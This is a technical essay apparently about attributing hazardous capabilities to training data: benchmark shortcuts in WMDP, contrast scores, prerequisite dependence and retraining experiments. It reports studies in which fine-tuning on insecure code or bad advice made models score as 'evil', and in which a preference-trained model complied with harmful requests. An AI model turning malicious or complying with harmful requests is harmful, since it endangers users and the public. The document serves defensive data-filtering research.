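Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was ordinary, and the other half contained slanted opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical errors. Training on such data can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, so a second language model scored each result for "evil". On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence lowered this score more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. For insecure code, the summary of *Concept Influence*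 gives an evil score of about 10% after training on only the most influential examples, compared with about 1% after training on the full dataset.

The researchers took one response about revenge, which also mentioned some legal and administrative matters, and grouped the influential training examples by topic. Ordinary influence functions picked out examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence picked out examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality. A developer would want this kind of improvement for the microbiology chapter, although the evidence is one response with rough topic labels.

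The advantage was smaller on a real dataset of assistant conversations. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, though the difference was within the error bars, and better when they kept more than 10%. A much faster shortcut, which multiplies the document's activations by the concept direction, beat both. Because it needs no gradients, it scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. A model trained on the 5% of conversations that the shortcut rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. The shortcut is less reliable when the training data and the test are about different things, and on the mathematical errors it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

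Kowal and colleagues traced traits such as malice and sycophancy, but hazardous knowledge may not behave like a trait. Strengthening a concept inside the model also doesn't guarantee that the model can answer a question. The probe has a version of the query problem as well. If a developer trains it to separate hazardous biology papers from random web pages, the easiest direction to find is probably "biology", and the chapter will rank highly again. To avoid this, the comparison texts would have to be ordinary biology.

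### What a WMDP score contains

WMDP includes some general science by design. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists general chemical knowledge among the topics of the chemistry questions. Models built for programming also do well on the benchmark. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, Qwen3-Coder answers 83.2% of the biology questions correctly, and the best model in the comparison, Llama 4 Maverick, answers 86.4%. This is only weak evidence that broad knowledge helps a lot on the benchmark, since coding models are also trained on plenty of general text.

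Models can also gain points by picking up on patterns in the answer options. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models that were shown the options without the questions scored 55%, 51% and 50%.

All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, they would have overlapped on about 179, so the models were probably using the same cues. The researchers removed those 405 questions and called the remaining 868 the robust subset. Based on the published figures, the same three models would score only about 27% to 34% on this subset without seeing the questions. That is close to chance, but partly because the subset excludes every question that all three got right.

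In the cloze format, the model is given only the question, without the four answer options. The researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each answer, corrected for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. They first dropped 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

Both changes lower scores considerably. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, gets 72% on the full benchmark, 89% on the 405 shortcut questions, 65% on the robust subset and 46% in the cloze format. Some of the drop has causes other than shortcuts. The removed questions may have been easier anyway, and hiding the options takes away legitimate help as well as cues.

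Answering a question correctly from its options alone can also take real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of four options: styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other items don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and pick the can for a good reason. *BenchMarker* therefore has models reconstruct the missing question, and reports a shortcut only if they answer correctly but reconstruct the question wrongly. *Deep Ignorance* did not make this distinction, so its robust subset may have lost some questions that do test biology.

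The robust subset should reduce the credit that attribution gives a chapter for teaching test-taking, but not the credit for teaching general biology. A textbook question stays in the subset if no model can guess its answer from the options, and the chapter will rank highly for it. The cloze format may even favour the chapter if the developer traces the log-probability of the full answer, because any text that makes biological terms more likely can raise that log-probability. Subtracting the log-probabilities of the wrong answers should cancel much of this effect.

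Practice with the multiple-choice format seems to add little, at least in models that have already had a lot of it. *Deep Ignorance* reports that extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised accuracy on the robust subset by about 2 points in each of two models. One of the paper's failed experiments is more worrying. The researchers had a language model rewrite papers on hazardous topics so that the contents were false, hoping that training on the result would leave a model misinformed. One version was full of references to high-school cell biology. Training on these texts often raised the benchmark scores. The researchers suspect that biology-flavoured text made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions, but they didn't test this explanation, and some true statements may have survived the rewriting. If they are right, an introductory chapter could raise a hazard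 score without teaching any of the facts that the benchmark tests.

### The contrast score and its limit

A developer can try to subtract the general part. For each hazard question $q_h$, they write a harmless question $q_b$ that uses the same basic science in the same format. A question about a dangerous bacterium might have a partner about a yoghurt culture, where both depend on knowing how bacteria grow. The contrast score of a document is

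$$C(z) = I(q_h,z) - I(q_b,z),$$

with signs chosen so that positive influence means the document helped. Here are invented scores for three texts:

| Training text | Influence on the hazard question | Influence on the harmless question | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology chapter | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Hazardous text | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Collection of quiz questions | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

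By influence on the hazard question, the chapter comes first. By contrast, the hazardous text does, and the other two drop out.

The subtraction is more useful the better the harmless questions match the hazard questions. *Deep Ignorance* uses high-school and college biology questions from a general knowledge test to check that a model keeps its harmless biology, and leaves out virology because it overlaps with WMDP. That set is a reasonable start, but nobody matched its questions one by one to the hazard questions. The subtraction also adds noise. If each score in the table had a typical error of 0.05, independent of the others, the contrast would have a typical error of 0.07, several times the chapter's contrast of 0.02. Averaging over 100 pairs would reduce that error to 0.007.

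Both scores are worth keeping as well as the difference. A text with no influence on either question would have the same contrast as the chapter, about zero, but the developer should treat the two very differently. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025), a study of training data for models that handle images and text, scores each example against several capabilities and assigns it to every capability whose score is within a set tolerance of the example's highest. With a tolerance of 0.05, the chapter would count towards both questions.

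A more serious problem is that a real prerequisite also supports both questions. Suppose that, lucky guesses aside, a model answers the hazard question only if it has both the basics and the specialist knowledge. It has the basics with probability 0.9 if the chapter is in its training data and 0.3 if not, and it has the specialist knowledge with probability 0.8 either way. Its success rate on the hazard question is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the chapter and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 without it. If the harmless question needs the same basics and an equally familiar fact about yoghurt, its success rate also falls from 0.72 to 0.24. The contrast is therefore zero, even though deleting the chapter would cut the model's success rate on the hazard question by two-thirds.

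If the hazard question and its partner in this example instead both needed only the basics, their success rates would each fall from 0.9 to 0.3 without the chapter, and the contrast would again be zero. The chapter's rank would then be purely an artifact of the query.

The contrast can even turn negative for a prerequisite. If the model has the specialist knowledge with probability 0.4 instead of 0.8, removing the chapter lowers its success on the hazard question by only 0.24, but still lowers success on the harmless question by 0.48. The contrast of −0.24 makes the chapter look as if it mainly supports harmless biology, though the hazard question depends on it as much as before. Measuring log-probability instead brings the contrast back to zero, because both success rates fall by a factor of three, but it can't make the contrast positive.

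If the partners are well matched and the scores are accurate, a contrast near zero means the chapter has no special influence on the hazard questions, so the developer has no reason to treat it as hazardous text. The hazardous skill could still depend on the chapter.

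## When a hazardous skill really rests on basic science

A hazardous skill can depend on an introductory microbiology chapter in several senses, and a developer who confuses these senses may delete a text for no benefit or keep one whose removal would have helped.

### Kinds of dependence

Some knowledge may be necessary, meaning that a model without it can't learn the skill from any realistic amount of specialist text. Other knowledge only speeds up learning, so a model without it needs more specialist text to reach the same level. Both can be prerequisites, and it may be impossible to distinguish them with a single experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with basic biology learns a specialist skill from 1,000 passages, while a model without it needs 4,000. If the corpus has 2,000 such passages, only the first model learns the skill, so basic biology looks necessary. If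 it has 10,000, both models learn the skill, and basic biology looks irrelevant. Basic science that only speeds up learning therefore matters most when specialist text is scarce, as it is after a developer filters out most but not all of the hazardous text.

A skill can also need microbiology without needing this chapter. Suppose each text on the subject has an independent 1% chance of teaching the model some basic idea. With 1,000 such texts, the model fails to learn the idea with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Deleting one text raises that probability by less than one in a million, because the other texts supply the same knowledge (substitution), but if all 1,000 are deleted, the model never learns the idea. Each text therefore has a leave-one-out effect close to zero, even though the skill depends completely on the subject.

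This makes it odd for one standard textbook chapter to rank far above the rest. If thousands of texts teach the same basics, the credit should be spread across them, and all of them may produce small gradients anyway in a model that has mastered those basics. A developer can check where other introductory chapters on the same material rank. If they rank about as high, the subject may be the reason, but if this chapter stands alone, the cause is more likely something peculiar to it, such as its layout or an unusual passage.

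A model may need basic science to learn a hazardous skill but not to use it. Basic vocabulary might help the model make sense of a specialist paper during training, after which it can repeat the paper's conclusion without the basics. Or it might work out the answer from basic principles each time. Removing the basics before training would interfere with both, while unlearning them afterwards would interfere only with working out the answer. A retraining test can't separate the two cases by itself, but a developer could put the missing basics into the retrained model's prompt. If its performance recovers, the model uses the basics when answering. If it doesn't, the model may have failed to learn something from the specialist texts that a textbook can't replace.

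### Skills that speed up other skills

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, tested whether language models learn some skills faster when they also learn others, as students do. They define a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own set of texts, where training on some of the texts improves the model's predictions on the rest. To compare two skills $A$ and $B$, they choose a target level of prediction error on $B$. Write $n_B$ for the amount of data a model needs to reach it when training on $B$ alone, and $n_{AB}$ for the total amount when training on an even mixture of $A$ and $B$. Skill $A$ has an edge to skill $B$ if

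$$n_{AB} \le n_B.$$

In an ordered skill set, some skills have edges to others, but not every skill has an edge to every other. For $A$ to have an edge to $B$, the half of the training mixture that teaches $A$ must help the model learn $B$ at least as much as the examples of $B$ it replaces. This is a demanding test of whether $A$ helps, but an edge doesn't mean that $A$ is necessary, because the model can also learn $B$ from examples of $B$ alone.

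They found several such edges:

| Target skill | Skills added to the training mixture | Compared with training on the target alone |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the third variable in a chain of logical clues | Finding the first and second variables | Same error in 35.9% fewer steps |
| Predicting the ones digit of a three-digit sum | Predicting the tens digit | Same error in 32% fewer steps |
| Writing questions in Spanish | Writing questions in English; answering questions in both languages | 4.1% lower error with a quarter of the Spanish question-writing examples |
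| Detecting a text's stance | Matching related texts | 11% lower error |

The addition result shows that an edge need not follow the logic of the subject. Practice with the tens digit helped the model learn the ones digit, although nobody needs the tens digit to work out the ones digit. A microbiology chapter could likewise help a model learn a hazardous skill faster without containing anything a human expert would call a foundation for it, and an expert's list of foundations could include subjects that make no difference to the model's learning.

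The share of possible edges that are present also depends heavily on how researchers divide the data into skills. When Chen and colleagues treated types of instruction in one dataset as skills, 97.4% of the possible edges were present. The share was 3.9% when they used the sources of a legal corpus, and 42.7% when they used task categories in a third dataset. There may be no edge between "introductory biology" and "hazardous biology", even though both are sensible categories to a person. The experiments also used small models, and the one for the logical clues had 125 million parameters. That model had already gone through general pretraining, so the result can't show what happens when a model lacks general knowledge.

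### Theories that assume prerequisites

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) describes models that learn concepts from texts and, through those concepts, acquire skills arranged in levels. In this framework, a model acquires a skill only if it has learned at least one concept linked to that skill and has every prerequisite on the level below.

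Under such a rule, small gaps in basic knowledge add up. If a skill has $k$ prerequisites and the model has each one with independent probability $p$, it has all of them with probability $p^k$. With five prerequisites, removing enough basic science to lower $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce the chance of having them all from 59% to 3%, whether the advanced skill is harmful or harmless. But Nayak and Varshney assume this rule in order to explain why some abilities appear suddenly as models grow and why progress on others stalls. Because the rule is an assumption, it is not evidence that real models need introductory biology before they can learn anything more specialised.

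*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) treats a complex skill as a set of basic skills applied together. Its main result is that as models and training data grow, competence on these combinations improves almost as fast as competence on the basic skills. With 10,000 basic skills there are more than 400 trillion sets of four, far more than any corpus could illustrate, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must have learned combinations it never saw in training. If dangerous skills work like this, a model could assemble one from harmless basic skills, and deleting hazardous text would not be enough to prevent it.

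However, this theory also assumes dependence, because it defines the complex skill as a combination of the basic ones. It further assumes that a fixed set of true skills underlies all text, that the known relations between model size, data and prediction error continue to hold, and that multiple-choice questions about a text capture nearly all of the model's avoidable errors on it. A hazardous skill might not fit the theory if, for example, it relies on one obscure fact that no combination of general skills can supply.

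### What ranks highly for methods and for facts

Attribution on large models gives more direct evidence about which texts matter for which tasks. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC on two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to score 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens). For each model, the study used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions about two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations.

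At least one of the 500 top-ranked documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, the researchers found the answer in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. Lower-ranked documents contained answers to steps of the calculation for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

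The documents that ranked highly for reasoning tended to show a method. A formula or code for calculating slopes appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others. This overlap was mostly absent for similar-looking questions that required no reasoning, although the layout of the worked steps seems to account for part of it.

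A benign text near the top of a ranking is less surprising when the capability query requires problem-solving than when it requires factual knowledge. If the task involves a calculation, a chapter that teaches the calculation may have a real influence without mentioning anything hazardous. A four-choice hazard benchmark mostly tests factual knowledge, so the same chapter's high rank there would need another explanation, such as its general vocabulary or the format of its review questions.

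Some of the high-ranked documents made no sense. For example, the larger model's top document for one reasoning question was unrelated to the prompt. Ruis and colleagues suspected noise because influence fell most steeply with rank for that question. They also divided the scores by gradient norm before reading the documents, to filter out some of the noise.

Ruis and colleagues did not retrain the models without the high-ranked pretraining documents. They did test removal on fine-tuning data, and deleting documents chosen by influence lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than deleting random ones. They also scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so they could have missed rare documents with a much larger influence on reasoning, although they think this unlikely for arithmetic on small numbers.

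### High-ranked sentences without the target property

The closest controlled analogue to the microbiology chapter is an experiment on grammar and general knowledge. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) split a training corpus into sentences with a certain property and sentences without it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another only on the sentences without the property. They then kept the test questions that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model got wrong, and checked which training sentences ranked highly for those questions. Sentences with the property correspond to hazardous text, and a high-ranked sentence without it corresponds to the microbiology chapter.

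They used GPT-2-style models with up to about 356 million parameters, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, each test question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. The rankings below come from K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, and use a contrast between the correct and incorrect sentences, much like the contrast score for hazard questions.

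| Property | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the filtered model | Share of top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Words that usually need a negative, such as "anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| Quantifiers after "there are", such as "few" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |

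Removing the sentences lowered accuracy to about chance or below for three of the four properties. The exception was quantifiers, where the filter caught only 78% of the relevant sentences in a manual check.

Many of the highest-ranked sentences lacked the property, but most of these were related to it. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself", since both link a pronoun to an earlier noun. Words that need a negative drew support from sentences that contained a negation but not the word itself. For reflexives, models trained on more data relied more on related sentences and less on sentences with the reflexive itself. If hazardous knowledge behaves similarly, general texts may rank higher for a larger model than tests on a small model would suggest.

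Facts were harder to isolate. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned 659 of the 3,221 facts whose two entities, such as Paris and France, appeared together in at least ten sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both entities of a learned fact. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named it without the other. The filtered model still got 398 of the 659 facts right, perhaps because it guessed common answers or because the filter missed unusual names. That left 261 facts that only the unfiltered model got right.

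In the top ten sentences for such facts, K-FAC's results on Wikipedia break down as follows:

- 66% named only one of the two entities.
- 19% named both.
- 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name followed by a date. Most of these also named a correct entity, so this group overlaps with the others.

A sentence that names only Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city, even though it can't teach that Paris is the capital of France. Sindlinger and colleagues consider this reasonable to some extent, since such sentences are far more common than those naming both entities. The researchers attribute the fragments to normalisation, which favours short texts. In a science corpus, lines from a book's index might get the same boost. One top ten can therefore contain direct evidence, general support and scoring artifacts.

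The experiments do not show how much the supporting sentences contributed. Sindlinger and colleagues judged these sentences relevant by their features, such as containing a pronoun or an entity name, but never removed them alone to see whether the model got worse. In the grammar experiments, the supporting sentences stayed in both models' training data. In the factual experiments, the researchers removed some sentences naming a single entity, but always together with the sentences naming both entities. They also did only one training run per setting and scored a sample of about 5 million sentences.

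### Learning from related evidence

Other researchers have tested whether models can learn a grammatical construction from related ones by removing it from the training data. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) did this for phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which put "a" before a plural. Models learned the construction even when no training sentence contained it, but this depended on related constructions being present. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied the same idea more widely, for example by removing subjects with a prepositional phrase attached. Models trained without them judged grammaticality nearly as well as models trained on the full data.

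This seems to conflict with the large drops that Sindlinger and colleagues found, but the filters differed. For reflexives and words like "anymore", their filter removed every sentence containing one of the words, so the filtered model had hardly any chance to learn how those words are used. A model that has seen all the words can more easily work out a new arrangement of them. Removing hazardous text could have either effect, depending on whether the key terms also appear in ordinary science texts.

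In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added sentences instead of removing them to test whether models learn grammar from indirect evidence, with mostly negative results. They added sentences containing invented words to a corpus of 675,000 Wikipedia sentences, repeating each up to 100 times, and tested seven kinds of grammatical knowledge. In one test, the model had to prefer "herself" over "himself" after the invented word in a sentence about devotion. The added sentence was either the same one, one with the same structure but different words (the invented word "is painting herself"), or one with a different structure (the invented word "judges her work"). Models learned from identical sentences. For some kinds of knowledge, they failed to learn even when only the other words differed, and sentences with a different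 structure rarely helped.

The studies test different kinds of learning. A model can work out "a beautiful five days" from general patterns that appear throughout the corpus. Oba and colleagues tested whether very small models, trained on a very small corpus, could learn the properties of one new word from a few sentences about it. If the difference carries over to science, introductory texts could help a model with general principles and reasoning, but a specific hazardous fact would still have to come from text that states or nearly states it. This is speculative, since none of these experiments involved science.

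Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ran the missing test for grammar by removing the high-ranked indirect sentences and retraining. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences with a normalised form of EK-FAC and used hand-written rules to set aside those that directly showed the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus. For comparison, they removed random sets of the same size with similar sentence lengths and word frequencies.

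Removing the high-ranked indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and with all five sets of starting parameters. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was specific to each phenomenon: removing its own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing another phenomenon's. Matching words didn't explain the effect, since removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest did less damage. The influential sentences more often shared structure with the phenomenon, meeting some of the structural conditions in the rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

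Five phenomena had enough direct examples to remove 60,000 of those instead, and this did less damage than removing the indirect ones. Texts that never show the target can therefore matter more than texts that do, at least when many direct examples remain. The hand-written rules may also have let some direct examples into the indirect set.

The largest losses call for some caution because they mostly occurred for phenomena the models had barely learned. On one of these, the full models scored 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A further fall from there means the model picks the wrong sentence even more often, which is different from losing a skill it had. Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 sentences at a time, so their result shows that models depend on a kind of text, but any one of those sentences might have been replaceable.

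## How to test dependence by retraining without the text

Dai and colleagues removed indirect evidence from a corpus, retrained the model, and showed that its grammar depends on that evidence. A developer can test the introductory texts in a hazard ranking the same way, by removing a group of them and measuring their combined effect on the hazard score. Removing the microbiology chapter alone wouldn't work if that lowers the score by 0.01 points and two runs on identical data often differ by a whole point, because the developer couldn't detect such a small effect.

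If the hazard score falls when the ranked texts are removed, that one removal isn't enough to show why. Those texts may matter, but removing any other biology texts might have lowered the score as much, or the model may just have had less training data. To rule out the last two explanations, the developer trains on several versions of the corpus, called arms.

### The arms

| Arm | What the developer takes out | What it shows |
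|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | Nothing | The starting point for every comparison |
| Random text removed | Random documents, as many tokens as the ranked set | The cost of losing any text |
| Ranked benign texts removed | High-ranked texts with no hazardous content | The effect of the texts the attribution method picked |
| Matched control removed | Texts alike in subject, size, length and quality, but not highly ranked | How much of that effect comes from the subject |
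| All introductory text removed | Every introductory science text, ranked or not | Whether the skill depends on the subject as a whole |
| Hazardous text removed | Every text that directly states unwanted knowledge | How much the hazardous text teaches |
| Both removed | All introductory text and all hazardous text | Whether the two depend on each other |
| Ranked texts added back | All introductory text except the ranked texts | Whether the ranked texts are enough by themselves |

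The matched control takes the most work. For each highly ranked text, the developer looks for a mid-ranked text on the same topic, from the same kind of source, and of similar length and quality. A reprint of the highly ranked text can't serve as its match, because if either copy were removed, the model could still learn the same material from the other.

Removing text also shortens training unless other text replaces it. The simplest solution is to replace whatever is removed with new text on unrelated subjects, so that all the arms train on the same number of tokens. Without replacement text, the larger removals need their own controls that remove equal amounts of random text, because removing all the introductory text in a corpus takes out far more than removing only the ranked part.

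Everything else should stay the same across arms. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) describes a similar fine-tuning experiment. The researchers shuffle the data with a fixed seed, take the first 64,000 examples, and select 1,600 of them. They then delete those examples, double their weight, or rewrite the answers in one of two opposite directions. Because the selection never changes, they can study what to do with the examples separately from which examples matter. A developer could add an arm that doubles the weight of the ranked texts. If neither deleting the texts nor doubling their weight changes the hazard score, that is stronger evidence against dependence than seeing no change from deletion alone.

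### What to measure

Each arm gets three scores: hazardous capability, general science, and an unrelated ability such as arithmetic. The general science score shows whether the removal worked. If the developer deletes every introductory biology text they can find and the model is still just as good at college biology, it learned its biology somewhere else, and an unchanged hazard score is weak evidence that the hazardous capability doesn't depend on introductory biology. The score on the unrelated ability shows whether the model has become worse overall.

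*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports a retraining test on OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. After training on 378,341 pairs of better and worse responses, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, followed it. The researchers ranked the pairs by three methods, removed the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000, and retrained the model. For comparison, they also removed equal numbers at random.

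The model trained on all the data gave harmful responses 7.6% of the time. Removing the 30,000 pairs that the paper's own method ranked highest lowered this to 2.9%, compared with 6.7% for removing a random 30,000. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems barely changed. Refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 9.2%, but they also rose to 8.8% after the random removal, so most of the increase did not depend on which pairs were removed.

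Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs with one set of prompts and measured the result with another. The developer should likewise split the hazard benchmark, using one half to rank the texts and the other to test. Otherwise the test will overstate the ranked set's effect, because the ranking favors texts that happened to help with those particular questions.

### A worked example

These figures are invented. They are percentages of four-choice hazard questions that the model answers correctly, averaged over several runs per arm.

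| Arm | Hazard score | Fall from the full corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 60 | – |
| Random text removed | 59.5 | 0.5 |
| Ranked benign texts removed | 57 | 3 |
| Matched control removed | 57.5 | 2.5 |
| All introductory text removed | 45 | 15 |
| Hazardous text removed | 32 | 28 |
| Both removed | 30 | 30 |

The ranked arm scores 2.5 points below the random arm, but the matched control, which removes ordinary biology texts of the same kind, scores 2 points below it. The ranking therefore accounts for only 0.5 points of the gap. A developer who ran only the ranked and random arms would see the full 2.5 points and conclude that the ranked texts were especially important. The subject clearly matters, because the score falls by 15 points when all introductory text is removed.

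That fall could still be a query artifact. Perhaps the introductory texts answer some of the hazard questions by themselves, with no help from hazardous text. The arm with both removed helps here. Write $S$ for the full-corpus score, $S_{-H}$ for the score without hazardous text, $S_{-B}$ for the score without introductory text, and $S_{-BH}$ for the score without either. The interaction is

$$(S - S_{-H}) - (S_{-B} - S_{-BH}) = (60 - 32) - (45 - 30) = 13.$$

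The hazardous text adds 28 points if the model has the basics and 15 if it lacks them, a difference of 13. The introductory text adds 15 points alongside the hazardous text but only 2 without it, which gives the same difference, $(60 - 45) - (32 - 30) = 13$.

If the introductory texts had contributed their 15-point gain directly, the gain should have remained after the hazardous text was removed, but it didn't. This result supports the prerequisite explanation, which the contrast score couldn't do.

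Scores of 32 and 30 are close to the 25% that guessing would give, so the score had little room to fall. But the model trained on all the introductory text and no hazardous text scores 32, only 7 points above guessing, so the introductory text can't add 15 points by itself.

The size of the interaction depends on the scale. Measured from the guessing level, the model scores 35 points with both kinds of text, 7 without the hazardous text, 20 without the basics and 5 without either. Removing the hazardous text lowers the score by 28 points when the basics are present and 15 when they are absent. As proportions, those losses are 80% and 75%, so on that scale there is almost no interaction. Both results are consistent with the same dependence because, as in the yoghurt example, a model that needs both the basics and the specialist knowledge loses about the same fraction of its score without one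 of them, whether or not it has the other. The developer should choose a scale before seeing the results.

The example leaves out the eighth arm. If adding the ranked texts back raised the score from 45 to nearly 60, they would be sufficient, but an equal amount of matched text would probably do as well, because the ranked texts differ so little from the matched control. The developer could test this by adding back the matched text instead.

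### How many training runs

Suppose the scores of models trained on the same data with different seeds have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 point. With $n$ seeds per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the 0.5-point gap between the ranked and matched arms to equal two standard errors,

$$0.5 = 2\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad n = \frac{8}{0.5^2} = 32.$$

With 32 seeds in each of the two arms, a true gap of 0.5 would pass the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 63 seeds per arm.

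Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. The interaction combines four averages, so its standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, or about 1.2 points with three seeds per arm. That is small enough to detect an interaction of 13 points easily. The developer could run 32 seeds in each of the ranked and matched arms and three in each of the other six, for a total of 82 runs.

Running more seeds to resolve a half-point gap may not be worthwhile, since half a point is only about four of the 868 questions in the robust subset of WMDP biology. With eight seeds per arm, the standard error is 0.5 points, so if the observed gap is 0.5 points, a true gap above 1.5 is unlikely. If a gap of 1.5 points wouldn't change how the developer treats the ranked texts, they can stop at eight seeds.

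Sharing seeds between arms might also help. If the ranked and matched models start from the same parameters and see the remaining texts in the same order, some of the random variation may cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired scores, 16 pairs would give the same precision as 32 uncorrelated pairs. But small changes in the data can make two training runs diverge quickly, so the developer should estimate the correlation from a few pairs before relying on it.

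Testing one model on more questions can't replace training with more seeds. When Xiao and Aranguri removed random sets of pairs, the harmful response rate was 6.8% after removing 3,000 pairs, 8.2% after removing 12,000 and 6.7% after removing 30,000. The 95% intervals for the last two don't overlap, even though both sets were chosen at random. The researchers computed the intervals by resampling the test prompts, which captures variation between prompts but not between training runs.

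### Reading the results

| Pattern | Likely reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the ranked texts costs no more than removing random text | A scoring artifact, or substitution by other texts | Check the arm without any introductory text |
| Ranked and matched removals cost about the same, and more than random removal | The subject matters and the ranking adds little | Ask about the subject instead of these texts |
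| Ranked removal costs clearly more than matched removal, in general science too | The ranking found unusually useful teaching texts | Compare their contents with the matched texts |
| The hazard score falls and general science doesn't | The "benign" texts may contain hazardous passages | Reread them, starting with the highest-scoring tokens |
| All three scores fall together | General damage, perhaps from losing high-quality text | Improve the match on quality |
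| Removing all introductory text lowers general science but not the hazard score | The skill doesn't need this science, at least with this much hazardous text | Repeat with less hazardous text |
| Introductory text is worth as much without hazardous text as with it | A query artifact | Look for hazard questions that need only general science |
| Introductory text is worth much more when hazardous text is present | A prerequisite | Repeat at another model size |
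| Introductory text is worth more when hazardous text is absent | The two kinds of text overlap in what they teach | Check whether the hazardous texts explain the basics |

The fourth row should worry a developer most. Introductory texts teach ordinary biology, so removing enough of them to lower the hazard score should also lower the score on ordinary biology questions. If that score doesn't fall, the texts were probably contributing something more specialised. The developer can test a suspicious passage by cutting it out, returning the rest of the text to the corpus, and training again. If the hazard score stays down, the passage was responsible.

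These readings assume that the removals were clean and that the tests could register a change, and either assumption can fail.

### What earlier removal experiments found

In the best-known precedent, from 2023, Park and colleagues chose 50 facts that a small language model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. They removed three different sets of fine-tuning examples and trained eight models without each set.

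| Examples removed | Number | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All examples labelled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

Removing the texts that state a fact did less damage than removing the texts TRAK picked. Park and colleagues suggest several reasons. Some of the labels marking which texts state a fact may be wrong. A model may also combine facts from different texts. If one text puts the largest pyramid in Giza and another puts Giza in Egypt, the model can name the country with the largest pyramid, though neither text states the answer. Or it may learn the form of an answer, for example by working out that someone from Korea is Korean after reading that someone from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. The Giza text is a small example of the kind of prerequisite at issue with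 the microbiology chapter, because it supplies a fact the model uses to reach the answer without stating the answer itself.

The set of fact-stating examples was much smaller than the other two, and there was no matched control. Accuracy with nothing removed was also 100% by construction, because the researchers had picked facts the model got right. In the later experiment by Yu and colleagues, retraining with a new seed alone made about one answer in seven wrong. If retraining lowered accuracy by a similar amount in Park and colleagues' models, it could account for all of the two smaller drops. The 22-point gap between TRAK's set and the fact-stating set would remain, because retraining affects both.

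That gap also looks less reliable in the later work, where retraining without TRAK's set hurt the model no more than retraining without the fact-stating examples until Yu and colleagues changed the loss. Whether a ranking finds the texts that matter most therefore depends on details of the method.

Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that matches images to captions. For a given image-caption pair, they removed the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest, which were less than 0.5% of the data. This lowered the model's similarity score for the pair by 0.36, compared with 0.11 when they removed the 400 examples most similar to the pair. They averaged over ten training runs for each removal.

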